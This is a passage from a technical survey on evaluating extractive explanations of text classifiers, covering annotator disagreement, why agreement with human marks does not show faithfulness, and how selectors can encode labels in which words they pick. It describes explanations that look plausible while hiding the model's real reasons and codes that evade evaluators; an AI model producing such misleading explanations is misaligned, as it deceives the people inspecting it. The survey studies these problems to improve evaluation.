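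Some of the disagreement between annotators is related to age and ethnicity. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, collected marks from 744 people in six groups, defined by two age bands and three ethnicities (Black, Latino and white). They compared marks only on texts where all six groups had chosen the same label, so disagreement about the label could not explain the differences. Younger Black annotators' marks matched those of other groups least well on the sentiment tasks, while white annotators' marks were on average closest to everyone else's.

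Jakobsen and colleagues then extracted explanations from 16 language models and found that these generally agreed best with older annotators, white annotators, or both. Token F1 averaged 0.29, and the gap between the best- and worst-matched groups averaged 0.054. This gap is modest, but researchers often present differences of 0.05 between methods as progress. Each group contributed only one annotation per text, so individual habits account for some of the variation.

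Even one person can have several reasons for the same label. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) had annotators judge whether a statement followed from a text and whether it followed from a matching image, and explain each answer in writing. The label stayed the same in 391 pairs of answers, but the reason changed in 157 of those (40%). The sample consisted of cases where disagreement had shifted between text and image, so the usual rate may be lower.

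### What the instructions ask for

Part of this variation comes from the task researchers set. For example, an invented beer review reads, "Smells fantastic, one of the best noses of any stout I've had." An annotator asked to mark *enough* to justify a high aroma rating might mark only *fantastic*, while one asked to mark *everything* relevant might add *best*. If annotators mark whole sentences, all 12 words count. A selector that picks *smells*, *fantastic* and *best* would have a precision of 33%, 67% or 100% under these three instructions, respectively.

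Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested the effect of instructions. They asked screened Mechanical Turk workers to mark the important words in 100 film-review snippets and 100 commonsense questions, under several sets of instructions. Small changes of wording, such as "word" or "part", made no consistent difference, but workers who saw examples with whole phrases marked then marked longer stretches than those who saw examples with single words marked.

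The most precise instruction was to mark a word only if removing it would make the worker less confident in the answer. It produced the shortest marks, with the fewest filler words, and improved agreement in some cases. But a worker who follows it literally might leave redundant evidence unmarked. In the stout review, they might mark neither *fantastic* nor *best*, because removing either word leaves the other.

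Chiang and Lee found that some explanation methods scored better against marks made by annotators who were given particular instructions. A ranking of methods may therefore partly reflect instructions that the published paper doesn't include.

The quality of the annotations also depends on the workers. Before the screening, workers with approval rates above 80% left about 17% of the annotations on the commonsense questions blank, although the instructions said that blank work would be rejected. Workers with rates above 95% left 1.7% blank, but some of them marked only the first word or scattered marks over words like *the*.

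Researchers who reuse a dataset often misjudge what its annotators did. Carton and colleagues expected FEVER's marks to be incomplete, while DeYoung and colleagues list them as complete. Carton and colleagues also expected complete marks in E-SNLI, but Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that annotators could mark just one piece of evidence for a contradiction under its guidelines. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend publishing annotators' instructions word for word.

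Better annotation design can remove some of the problem. Annotators for *DuTrust* (2021), a sentiment dataset, marked every separate set of words that would justify the label on its own, and other annotators rated each set for sufficiency, clarity and brevity. With marks like these, researchers could compare a selector's choice with whichever set it matches best, so picking the second insult would no longer count as a failure.

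### The case for using them anyway

Human marks are still useful. People agree well when the task is clear. On nearly 10,000 E-SNLI examples, three annotators per text reached a kappa of 0.74. In FEVER, MultiRC and Movie, the marked words alone were enough to predict the label accurately, so those annotators had found text that bears on it.

Annotations are also cheap to collect, given how often researchers can reuse them. DeYoung and colleagues paid medical professionals about $13 per article to mark all the evidence, which took 31 minutes on average. Reuse requires that the data stay available, which is a concern for the beer reviews. Wiegreffe and Marasović left them out of their survey because the dataset had been retracted.

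Incomplete marks matter less when an explanation is meant to help a reader. A moderator who has seen one clear insult doesn't need to see a second, and Wiegreffe and Marasović argue that a highlight can be valid without covering all the evidence. For such explanations, agreement with several people's marks is a sensible target if researchers also report how well the annotators agree with one another. On the film reviews, 69% precision would then indicate roughly human performance rather than an error rate of almost a third.

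## Why can agreement with annotations fail to show faithfulness?

Suppose every annotator agreed and nobody missed a word. A high precision would then show that an explanation picks the text people consider relevant. Researchers often want to go further and conclude something about the model:

1. People marked passage R as relevant to the aroma rating.
2. The explanation picks words from R.
3. So the model used R to predict the rating.

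The conclusion doesn't follow, because neither of the first two statements is about the model. The argument still needs the premise that the model relies on the same text as people do. The conclusion would also follow if we already knew the explanation was faithful, but then we wouldn't need the annotations to reach it.

### Do models rely on the text people would use?

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reject the missing premise with a counterexample in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*. They trained a BERT model on RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions about documents, and then blanked out the questions. With only the document and the answer options, the model gave the same answer as before in 64.0% of cases. Among answers that had been correct, the share was 68.4%.

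The model often didn't need the questions, though this doesn't prove that it ignored them when it had them. A faithful explanation of this model might leave out the question, even though a person could hardly justify an answer without mentioning it.

*To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align with actual model behavior?* (Prasad, Nie and colleagues, 2020) compared the words that influenced eight models with the words people expected to matter. The models judged whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The examples came from people who had tried to fool a model and then explained in writing why the correct label was right and why they thought the model had failed. The paper counted an input word as expected to matter if it appeared in that explanation, excluding common words such as *the*.

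*Integrated gradients* estimates each word's actual influence by adding up the gradients for that word as the input changes gradually from a blank to the real text. The correlation between expected and estimated influence, beyond what a randomly chosen explanation would give, ranged from 0.01 to 0.21. The highest value came from a model with 48.0% accuracy, while the most accurate model (58.1%) had a value of 0.07. These results cover only examples the models got wrong, where a mismatch seems more likely, and they depend on integrated gradients being faithful.

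Human annotations may not even show how people decide. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes had been secretly manipulated.

### A model that predicts aroma from taste

An invented review reads, "Smells of wheat with some yeast. Tastes wonderful, rich and perfectly balanced." Suppose a model predicts the aroma rating only from the text about taste, because aroma and taste ratings were correlated in its training data. Replacing *wonderful* with *dull* lowers the predicted aroma rating, but no change to the smell sentence affects it.

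| Picked words (k = 3) | Faithful to the model? | Subset precision |
|---|---|---|
| *wonderful*, *rich*, *balanced* | yes | 0% |
| *smells*, *wheat*, *yeast* | no | 100% |

Anyone who chose between these explanations by precision would choose the wrong one. They would then expect the model to give a low aroma rating to a delicious beer that smells stale, but the model would give it a high one.

This example assumes an existing model that reads the whole review. In the beer experiments, only the selector reads the whole review, but the words it chooses can still reveal information about the rating.

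### The four cases

What precision shows depends on two things, whether the model uses the marked text and whether the explanation is faithful:

| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Model uses the marked text** | High precision, and the usual conclusion is true | Low precision if the wrong words lie outside the marked text, high if they lie inside it |
| **Model uses other text** | Low precision, although the explanation is correct | High or low precision, depending on which wrong words it picks |

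High precision rules out only the case where the model uses text the annotators didn't mark and the explanation correctly reports this, while low precision rules out only a faithful explanation of a model that uses the marked text. Real models often use both marked and unmarked text, which makes intermediate scores even harder to interpret.

A high score can even be slight evidence against faithfulness. Suppose that 80% of models use the marked text, and that a new method is equally likely to be faithful or to just pick words people associate with aroma. A faithful method would score high on 80% of models, while one that picks aroma words would score high on all of them. After one high score, the probability that the method is faithful falls from 50% to 44%. A method that imitates people has this advantage whenever some models don't reason as people do.

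Researchers who explain graph neural networks, which process structures such as molecules, have run into the same problem. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) calls it incorrect to score an explanation against a known answer that the network doesn't rely on. A network can fail to rely on the answer even when researchers build it into the data. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes a network that ignores the pattern defining a class because constant terms inside the network already favour that class. Similarly, a beer model could give a high aroma rating unless it finds a complaint. No word in an enthusiastic review would then explain the high rating, although annotators would still have marked the aroma sentence.

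### What happens when aspects are correlated

In *Invariant Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained selectors under conditions that encourage a model to use the wrong aspect. For each aspect, they trained on 10,000 beer reviews whose aspect ratings were easy to predict from one another, whereas Lei and colleagues had picked reviews whose ratings were hard to predict from one another. The task was to classify the aspect as positive or negative using 10, 20 or 30 consecutive words.

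They use a simplified model of a review to illustrate the difficulty. The passage on smell, the passage on palate and the overall verdict are each positive or negative, and each matches the smell label 90% of the time. Training a selector only to help the predictor therefore doesn't favor the passage on smell over the other two.

A second group of reviews, perhaps of another brand, can distinguish the passage on smell from the overall verdict. Suppose 60% of the group's passages on smell are positive instead of 50%. A passage on smell still matches the label 90% of the time. But a positive overall verdict now matches it 92.6% of the time and a negative one 86.7%, so the verdict's relation to the label has changed.

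The INVRAT method uses this difference. One predictor receives the picked words, and a second also receives the review's group. If the second predicts better, the meaning of the picked words must vary between groups, and the training penalizes the selector for picking them.

Chang and colleagues compared INVRAT with RNP, their version of Lei and colleagues' method, and with 3PLAYER, which also trains the selector to leave as little useful text as possible unpicked. The table gives validation accuracy and precision for ten-word selections:

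| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 75.2%, 13.5% | 75.3%, 30.3% | 75.0%, 28.2% |
| 3PLAYER | 77.6%, 15.8% | 80.8%, 48.9% | 76.6%, 14.2% |
| INVRAT | 75.7%, 49.5% | 78.0%, 48.2% | 76.1%, 32.8% |

On appearance, RNP and INVRAT are almost equally accurate, but their precisions differ by 36 points. The published precision and recall imply that a typical review has about 24 words marked for appearance. Picking words at random from a review of average length (145 words) would therefore give a precision of about 16%, so RNP and 3PLAYER found appearance text no more often than chance.

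RNP's lower score does not show that it explained its own model badly. Its predictor received only the selected words, so it must have based its predictions on something in them. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that such selections may still reflect the model's behaviour faithfully. INVRAT scores higher because it trains a different model that relies more on text about appearance.

The paper reports one figure per setting, without margins of error, and the results are uneven. INVRAT's precision on palate is 32.8% at 10 words, 44.0% at 20 and 26.5% at 30. The gap on appearance, however, is large at all three lengths.

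An experiment on film reviews gives clearer evidence that a strange explanation can be correct. Chang and colleagues added a comma or full stop that correlated with the verdict in training, then changed the correlation sharply for testing. RNP picked the added mark in 78% of test reviews and reached 72.3% accuracy, while INVRAT never picked it and reached 87.1%. RNP's lower accuracy suggests that its model depended on the punctuation, which no annotator would have marked as a reason for the verdict.

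*Rationalization through Concepts* (2021) also suggests correlated ratings as the reason why competing methods matched the beer annotations less well than its own.

### Reasonable words from an unexplained selector

A selection can look sensible and still reveal little about the decision. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which an opaque classifier reads a whole sentence and decides whether it is positive or negative. A selector then picks the three words that best fit this decision, and a second classifier reproduces the decision from those words.

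The three words would probably agree well with human marks, but the selector chose them to fit a decision that the first classifier had already made. They don't show how the classifier made that decision. A single network could learn to imitate the first classifier and the selector together, and the result would look like an ordinary selector and predictor.

Zheng and colleagues also tested two real selectors on single-sentence film reviews. They replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time with a similar word, such as *story* with *narrative*. People judged that 91 of 100 replacements left the sentiment unchanged, and that in all 91 cases the original selection still supported the prediction.

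The selectors were less stable. When a replacement didn't change the prediction, the selection still changed in 33.5% of cases for one selector and 22.6% for the other. For the less stable selector, which was also the more accurate, over 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one.

Graduate students with machine-learning experience then studied ten examples and tried to tell the selector's real choices from mismatched ones. They got 45 out of 80 right, which is consistent with guessing.

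This is good evidence that people couldn't anticipate the selector, but not that its selections were unfaithful. Ju and colleagues warn that an explanation may change because the model's reasoning has changed, even if the sentence means the same to a person. Precision wouldn't show whether the selections were faithful either, since a selector can switch between words in the same marked passage without lowering its score.

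### Agreement can be trained in

Ju and colleagues concede that agreement has some value when a method has never used human annotations, because its similarity to them then probably comes from the model. This argument fails when a selector learns from the annotations directly, because it can then match them regardless of what the model does.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, imagine a reviewer who finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The system wrongly classifies the review as negative because it has learned to associate *Iran* with negative reviews. But its selector has learned from human annotations, and people tend not to give a country's name as a reason for disliking a film. So the selector passes *disappointed* to the predictor, which outputs "negative". The explanation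 would match human annotations, and a reader would think the system had made an innocent mistake about one word.

Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, keep agreement and faithfulness apart by giving each its own term in the training loss:

L = L_task + α_f · L_faith + α_p · L_plaus.

The first term rewards correct predictions. The plausibility term rewards an *extractor*, a network that scores every word, for giving high scores to words that people marked. The faithfulness term rewards the model when the top-scoring words are comprehensive and sufficient. Chan and colleagues report both measures as falls in confidence, so high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. The weights α_f and α_p set the importance of the faithfulness and plausibility terms, respectively.

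All three models in the following results on film-review sentences were trained with the faithfulness term. AUPRC is on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Source of the explanation | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human marks themselves | 100.0 | 0.232 | 0.249 |
| Integrated gradients | 48.1 | 0.292 | 0.171 |
| Separate extractor trained on human marks | 85.8 | 0.319 | 0.167 |

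Human annotations agree perfectly with themselves, but they were less faithful to the model than integrated gradients, whose AUPRC was barely above that of random scores (44.9). With three training runs per method, the gap in sufficiency is about three standard errors, but the gap in comprehensiveness could be due to chance.

When Chan and colleagues trained the separate extractor on human marks but dropped the faithfulness term, comprehensiveness fell to 0.142 and sufficiency worsened to 0.255. Across five datasets, this version had the highest agreement and the lowest faithfulness of the methods trained on human marks.

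The result in the last row of the table is good because the separate extractor learns only from human marks and the faithfulness term changes the *model* until it relies on the words the extractor picks. This is a reasonable way to build a new system, but it can't explain an existing one.

A user study by the same group shows that explanations resembling human annotations can mislead. Five people read sentences from film reviews with some words highlighted and guessed whether a model had classified each sentence as positive or negative. For A2R+P, a system trained on human annotations, they guessed correctly only 41.2% of the time, which is worse than chance. The model often predicted the wrong label while its highlights supported the right one. People were still slightly more confident in these guesses than in their guesses for any other trained system.

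In their earlier paper, Jacovi and Goldberg advised against using human-provided labels to test faithfulness, because an explanation should also work for wrong predictions.

### Changing the model to raise agreement

Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, keep the explanation method unchanged and train the classifier to rely more on the marked words. To the usual loss on full texts, they add a second loss that is lower when the classifier's score is higher on the marked words than on random words from the same text. They vary the weights of the two losses, which add up to 1, to get models ranging from the most accurate to those whose explanations agree best with people.

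They tested three kinds of classifier on three datasets, using LIME for the main results. For each of the nine combinations, they compared the original model with one chosen from the series. AUPRC rose in all nine, by 0.4 to 7.0 points, and accuracy rose slightly in five. The largest AUPRC gain came with by far the largest drop in accuracy, 9.4 points, for a simple word-count classifier of hate speech. On the same data, DistilBERT, a small language model, gained 1.1 points of AUPRC and lost 0.8 points of accuracy.

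The tradeoff can be steep, but it hardly mattered on most of these tasks. Resck and colleagues picked the models by hand from graphs of test results, so the half-point gains may partly reflect that choice.

They also checked faithfulness. Sufficiency improved by as much as 0.40 and never got worse, while comprehensiveness usually fell slightly. Some of the improvement may occur because a classifier trained on marked words alone has seen more such fragments.

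### When agreement is useful

Agreement can still answer a different question, whether a model is right for the right reasons. In *BAGEL*, a benchmark for graph neural networks, Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022) use separate tests to judge whether an explanation describes the model. They count only agreement with human rationales as an evaluation of the model itself. They object to calling this agreement "accuracy", because an explanation can match human reasons without containing the model's reasons.

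If other tests have established that an explanation is faithful, only the first column of the four-case table applies. Precision then shows whether the model uses the text that annotators marked or something else. RNP's 13.5% on appearance would be a useful warning that the model mostly uses unmarked text. On the beer reviews, though, even a faithful explanation with high precision would show only that the model uses text on the right topic, because the annotators marked text by topic rather than marking reasons.

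Agreement is also safer for comparing several explanations of one model when researchers know from other evidence that the model relies on the marked text. An explanation that misses that text has then probably failed. Using a single model isn't enough without this evidence, because if the model relies on other text, the comparison will favour whichever explanation best matches the human annotations.

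The published beer comparisons don't meet this condition. Each method trains its own selector and predictor, so a difference in precision may come from the models, as it did with INVRAT.

### Should explanations try to be convincing?

Plausibility may also be worth having for its own sake. *ExSum* (2022) accepts that correct explanations of some models should agree poorly with people. But if two explanations are equally correct, the one closer to what people expect may be better because it is easier to understand.

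Jacovi and Goldberg oppose making plausibility a goal. People explain things for several purposes, such as teaching, assigning blame and persuading, but someone who asks why a model made a prediction wants to understand the process, not to be persuaded that the prediction is right. A system designed to be convincing therefore doesn't match the user's goal, and when its prediction is wrong, a convincing explanation is more like a lie than an honest mistake. They consider this an ethical problem and want explanations to show the steps the model took, leaving the user to judge whether those steps make sense.

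Resck and colleagues reply that they train the model to use better reasons and never train the explanation method to convince anyone. This is a fair answer to the objection about persuasion, but it depends on LIME's explanations being faithful to the model, as they acknowledge in a footnote.

The user study *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) supports putting correctness first. People given explanations that were only 70% or 55% correct were significantly worse at predicting a model's behaviour than those given fully correct ones. Correctness wasn't always enough, however. Some participants predicted the model well but named the wrong feature when asked for its rule, and others described only the heatmap they had been shown.

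## Can low error come from information hidden in the choice of words?

Low error might seem to show what a model depends on, even if precision can't, because the predictor receives only the picked words. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) call this advantage "certification of exclusion" in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*.

But the selector has read every word. In an example from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, a selector picks only the first word of a text when the label is negative and only the last word when it is positive. The predictor can then get every label right by checking which end the word came from. The paper calls such selections *degenerate*. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, call the general problem *encoding*, in which the selector passes on the answer through its choice of features.

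### A digit from one pixel

Jethani and colleagues trained L2X on MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and let it pick one pixel per image. Its predictor identified 96.0% of the test digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network that received all the pixels.

A single pixel isn't enough to tell a 3 from a 7. The selector must have classified the digit and encoded the answer in the pixel's position, for instance by choosing one position for every 3 and another for every 7. The 784 possible positions are far more than enough to encode ten digits.

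The paper's first lemma generalizes this. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalizes every selected feature, then the best solution selects at most one feature per input, because its position can encode the class. Another lemma shows that when labels are uncertain, each possible selection can encode a different set of probabilities, such as "probably a 3, possibly an 8".

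These lemmas describe the best solution that sufficiently powerful networks could reach, but training may never find it. The beer selectors also have to pick exactly *k* words, so they can't gain by picking fewer. But a code still lowers their loss whenever *k* words can't contain all the review's information about the rating.

### A code inside the right sentence

A selector can encode the rating in its choice of words without lowering precision. For example, a selector with *k* = 5 can pick five words from the invented ten-word aroma sentence "Smells of wheat and hops with some yeast and fruit" in 252 ways, all with 100% precision. Half-star ratings from 1 to 5 have nine values, so each rating could have 28 subsets of its own.

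The code can even ignore the words themselves. There are four spaces between five picks, and the selector can either leave each one closed or skip one word there. This gives 16 patterns, the longest of which spans nine words, so the same code works in any sentence of at least that length:

| Rating to signal | Picked words (a blank marks a skipped word) |
|---|---|
| 3.0 | *Smells of wheat and hops* |
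| 3.5 | *Smells of wheat and* __ *with* |
| 4.0 | *Smells of wheat* __ *hops with* |

The selector doesn't know the drinker's rating, so it can only signal its best guess from the full review. The error can't fall below what the full text allows, but it can get very close. Rounding the guess to the nearest half star adds only about 0.08 to the reported error, which is typically around 2.2 for aroma. A paper would report perfect precision and low error for a system whose predictions don't depend on what the selected words mean.

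Whether a predictor can learn the code depends on its design. A recurrent network, which processes the words in order, could learn all 16 patterns, and so could a convolutional network with enough layers to cover nine positions. A network that covers only three positions at a time can still detect a skipped word between two picks. One that averages the picked words' embeddings loses their positions, but it could learn a code based on filler words, such as *and* for good beers and *of* for bad ones.

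All these predictors learn from the selector's picks. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) makes a similar point about a different kind of explanation, made of curves. If a flexible learner makes predictions from an explanation, their accuracy reflects the learner's capacity as well as the explanation.

The selector must also be able to produce the code. Lei and colleagues' recurrent selector could use the whole review, so it could in principle encode a verdict from the last line in its choice of words from the aroma sentence. Paulus and colleagues' selectors score each word using at most two neighbours on either side, so they can't gather evidence from the whole review. This makes the full code very unlikely in their results.

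### Leaving out the words that decide what matters

A selector can also mislead by picking relevant features and omitting the one that made them relevant. Jethani and colleagues give a medical example. For a patient with chest pain, an abnormal level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, means heart imaging is the best guide to the risk of death. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector could use the troponin level to choose the image, then leave the level out of its selection. The predictor can infer the level from the type of image it receives, but a person reading the explanation would not learn that troponin mattered.

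They call troponin a *control flow* feature because it determines which branch of the reasoning applies. Their second lemma shows that if each branch uses a different set of features and the objective penalizes every selected feature, the best solution for a jointly trained selector and predictor leaves out control flow features.

In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) found the same omission in a language model's explanations. They gave Llama 3 reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed either by "That is it" or by an instruction to reverse the adjectives. The model had to judge the film and select all the words it based its judgment on. In over 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that described the film but left out the second sentence, which determined which adjective applied to the film.

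### Testing the picks with an independent predictor

A predictor can learn a code only by training on the selector's picks. Jethani and colleagues' test, EVAL-X, therefore uses a predictor that has never trained on them:

1. For each training example, keep or hide every feature by a coin flip.
2. Train a new network, the evaluator, to predict the label from the features that remain. The coin flips don't depend on the example, so the pattern of hidden features reveals nothing about the label.
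3. Give the finished evaluator the selector's picks for the test examples.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of the selector's own predictor. A large drop suggests that the original predictor relied on a code.

REAL-X, their explanation method, uses the same idea during training. Its predictor trains only on random subsets of features, and its selector learns to pick features that help this predictor, with a penalty for each one. The predictor never adapts to the selector's picks, so it can't learn to decode information hidden in which features were picked.

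The MNIST results show how much this matters. INVASE is an earlier method that also trains its selector and predictor together. BASE-X is a version of REAL-X that trains the two networks together, included to check that any improvement comes from training them separately.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
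| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X falls almost to chance, about 10%. REAL-X also drops, by seven points, perhaps because its selector relies on quirks of its own predictor that the evaluator lacks.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to L2X. For each method, Jethani and colleagues chose the setting that selected the fewest features while keeping accuracy within 5% of the full network's. A method that can encode information in its choice of pixels meets this rule with just one, and L2X might have lost less accuracy with 50. But this also shows why accuracy is a poor guide to how many features an explanation needs.

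They repeated the test on chest X-rays, where the task was to tell enlarged hearts from normal ones and about half the hearts were enlarged. Under EVAL-X, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% and BASE-X's from 74.3% to 51.7%, while REAL-X did better than all three joint methods. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they showed enough to make the diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57. The ranking measures plausibility because it is a human judgment, but here it agrees with EVAL-X, which doesn't use human opinion.

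The synthetic data tested whether methods left out control flow features. Each example had eleven random numbers, and the sign of the eleventh determined which of two formulas set the label's probability. REAL-X picked the eleventh number every time in all three datasets, whereas the joint methods picked it in 24% to 62% of cases. On the first dataset, INVASE had a better AUROC than REAL-X when each used its own predictor (0.803 against 0.782, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but a worse one under EVAL-X (0.740 against 0.774). Someone who compared only the scores from the original predictors would therefore have preferred INVASE, even though it often left out the eleventh number.

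### Where EVAL-X falls short

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues built explanations that pass EVAL-X although they reveal almost nothing about the model (*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, 2023). They used a classifier to label a whole film review as positive or negative. Then, without using the classifier again, they picked the words in the review most typical of the predicted label in the training data.

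With one selected word, EVAL-X's accuracy was 61.5%, far below the classifier's 92.5%, so the test detected that information was hidden in the choice of word. With ten words, accuracy was 83.7%, just within the 10% drop that Hsia and colleagues allowed, and with 100 words it was 92.4%.

EVAL-X was right about these words, since *wonderful* does suggest a positive review. But the words only fit a prediction the classifier had already made, as in the system that Zheng and colleagues describe. Jacovi and Goldberg call a selector dominant if it bases its decision on one passage and outputs another.

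### What counts as encoding?

Jethani and colleagues demonstrated encoding without giving a general definition. Puli and colleagues define it by asking whether the act of picking adds information. A selector encodes if, for some selections *S* that it makes,

P(Y | X_S, the selector picked S) ≠ P(Y | X_S),

where Y is the label and X_S the values of the picked features. If the two sides are always equal, what a reader sees in the explanation is all there is.

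One of their examples uses three fair coins, *a*, *b* and *c*. The label copies *a* with a probability of 90% if *c* is 1, and copies *b* with the same probability if *c* is 0. A selector that picks *a* when *c* is 1 and *b* otherwise encodes *c* in its choice. Someone who knows only that *a* is 1 should give the label 1 a probability of 70%, because *a* may be irrelevant. Also knowing that the selector picked *a* raises the probability to 90%.

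The table compares this selector with two that don't encode, assuming a perfect evaluator. A log-probability closer to zero is better.

| Selection | Encodes? | Evaluator's accuracy | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c*, plus *a* or *b* as *c* dictates | no | 90% | −0.33 |
| only *a* or *b*, as *c* dictates | yes | 90% | −0.44 |
| always *a* | no | 70% | −0.61 |

Accuracy doesn't distinguish the first two selections, but log-probability does, because the evaluator is less confident than it should be. Puli and colleagues prove that when EVAL-X uses log-probabilities, an explanation with the best possible score never encodes. An explanation that encodes can still outscore one that doesn't encode but falls short of the best possible score.

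The distinction matters when researchers limit the number of picks, because the best score may be out of reach. Puli and colleagues ran REAL-X on images made of four patches, where a colour patch determined which of two animal pictures set the label. When limited to one patch, REAL-X selected the animal picture that set the label and left out the colour patch in every image. The limit partly explains this, since one patch can't show both the colour and the animal, but a fixed *k* can create the same problem in a beer review. Their score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for the information that the choice adds. With a large enough penalty and accurate estimates, it ranks every encoding explanation below every non-encoding one.

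Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, use the term *leakage* and set a stricter standard. *Label leakage* is essentially what Puli and colleagues call encoding. *Feature leakage* occurs when the selection reveals something about the unselected features. They prove that a selector avoids both only if the probability of each selection depends on nothing except the values of the features in it.

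To test whether existing methods leak, they built a problem small enough to calculate the lowest squared error that any leak-free selector could reach. It had ten binary features, and the methods trained on all 1,024 possible inputs. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all had errors below that limit. TabNet predicted perfectly from two features on average, although the formula for the label uses all ten.

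This is strong evidence that low squared error can come from leakage, and that REAL-X reduces the problem without removing it. But avoiding leakage entirely is hard. If a selector always picks *awful* when a beer review contains it, the predictor can infer from ten picks without *awful* that the drinker never used the word. Practically any method that picks the *k* highest-scoring words leaks in this way, even without a hidden code. For beer reviews, it is more useful to ask how much of the low error depends on leakage than whether there is any.

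Oosterhuis and colleagues' own method, SUWR, avoids leakage by uncovering features one step at a time and basing each choice only on what it has already uncovered. It must therefore make its first choice with none of the text uncovered. In a beer review, it would have to start with no information about where the aroma sentence is, so it is not well suited to selections of only five or ten words.

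### What researchers have measured on beer reviews

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* has the clearest results on beer reviews, using a version of the task where appearance is rated either positive or negative. It compares Lei and colleagues' selector with one that first predicts the label from the full review and then uses this prediction to choose words. Both select about 10% of the text.

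| Selector | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | 82.05% | 86.14% |
| With a predicted label | 87.10% | 68.37% |
| With a predicted label and an opponent | 86.16% | 85.67% |

Giving the selector a predicted label raised accuracy almost to the 87.59% of a classifier that uses the full review, but precision fell by 18 points. In one review that compares a beer to swamp water, the selector picked a full stop, *looks* and *no* twice. Precision recovers when the opponent in the last row is added. This opponent, which is also the basis of 3PLAYER, is a second predictor that predicts the label from the *unpicked* words.

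Another test used only the passages about appearance. A predictor trained on the words that the label-aware selector had left out was right 85.8% of the time, compared with 87.0% for the words it had picked. The selector had left out most of the evidence but still helped its own predictor reach nearly full accuracy, as one would expect if its choice of words encoded the label.

The paper suggests that such codes are less likely when the task is to predict a rating, because ratings give the selector more detailed feedback than two classes do. As support, it reports that Lei and colleagues' method reached 90.1% precision on the original rating task. This is a reasonable argument about what training tends to produce, but the 252 subsets show that a code is still possible.

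Liu, Niu and colleagues ask whether a selector can create a misleading correlation even when the data contain none. Suppose that full stops are equally common in positive and negative reviews, but a half-trained selector happens to pick them more often from positive ones. Full stops are then correlated with positive reviews, but only in the selected text. The predictor learns that a full stop means "positive", which rewards the selector for picking still more of them from positive reviews.

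A predictor can easily learn from uninformative picks. In one experiment, a selector was trained only to pick about 10% of each review, with no incentive to help the predictor. The predictor still reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews for aroma. A classifier trained on full reviews managed only about 58% on the same picks, which suggests the picks contained little obvious sentiment. The 58% probably understates how much they contained, because that classifier was not trained on such fragments.

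The 95% result didn't carry over to new reviews, so the predictor had mostly memorized its training data. Memorization can't explain the published squared errors, because they come from held-out reviews. The code on MNIST, however, did carry over to new images. Oosterhuis and colleagues also link leakage to overfitting, because the leaking methods predicted less well than SUWR in their tests on held-out data.

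Liu, Niu and colleagues then trained an attacker to pick words from a negative review that would make the predictor answer "positive", and vice versa. It usually succeeded against an ordinary predictor. They take this as proof that the predictor had learned meaningless patterns, but the attacker may sometimes have found genuine praise in a mostly negative review. Training the predictor to treat the attacker's picks as uninformative cut the attacker's success rate to about 50%. When about 10% of the text was selected, this training also raised precision from 69.3% to 78.3% on appearance and from 81.3% to 86.0% on aroma, but lowered it slightly on palate. Each figure comes from one random seed.

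All these beer experiments use two classes. The standard rating tables report only squared error and precision, which would not reveal a code, but they suggest that any code is far from complete. In Paulus and colleagues' results for correlated top-k on aroma, the error falls from 2.5 to 2.1 as *k* rises from 5 to 15. Five words can already be chosen in millions of ways, so a selector with an efficient code would gain almost nothing from ten more.

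An EVAL-X test for ratings would be more direct. Researchers would train an evaluator on random subsets of each review's words and compare its squared error on the selector's picks with the original predictor's. Keeping or dropping each word by coin flip would leave about 72 words of an average review, so subsets of about *k* words would better match the selector's picks. But few random sets of ten words contain much information about aroma. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy*, found that training on completely random selections left their predictor ineffective because the useful words were too rare. A high error from the evaluator could therefore mean that the selector used a code or that the evaluator had learned too little. Testing the same evaluator on ten-word selections that people consider informative would help distinguish these explanations.

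## What tests faithfulness more directly, and do those tests agree?

One can test whether a model depends on certain words by changing the text and observing the output. *Sufficiency* and *comprehensiveness*, the two measures from earlier sections that DeYoung and colleagues defined for ERASER, work this way.

### Keeping and deleting the picked words

Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for the full text x. Let r be the picked words and x∖r the text without them. Then

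sufficiency = m(x) − m(r), and
comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r).

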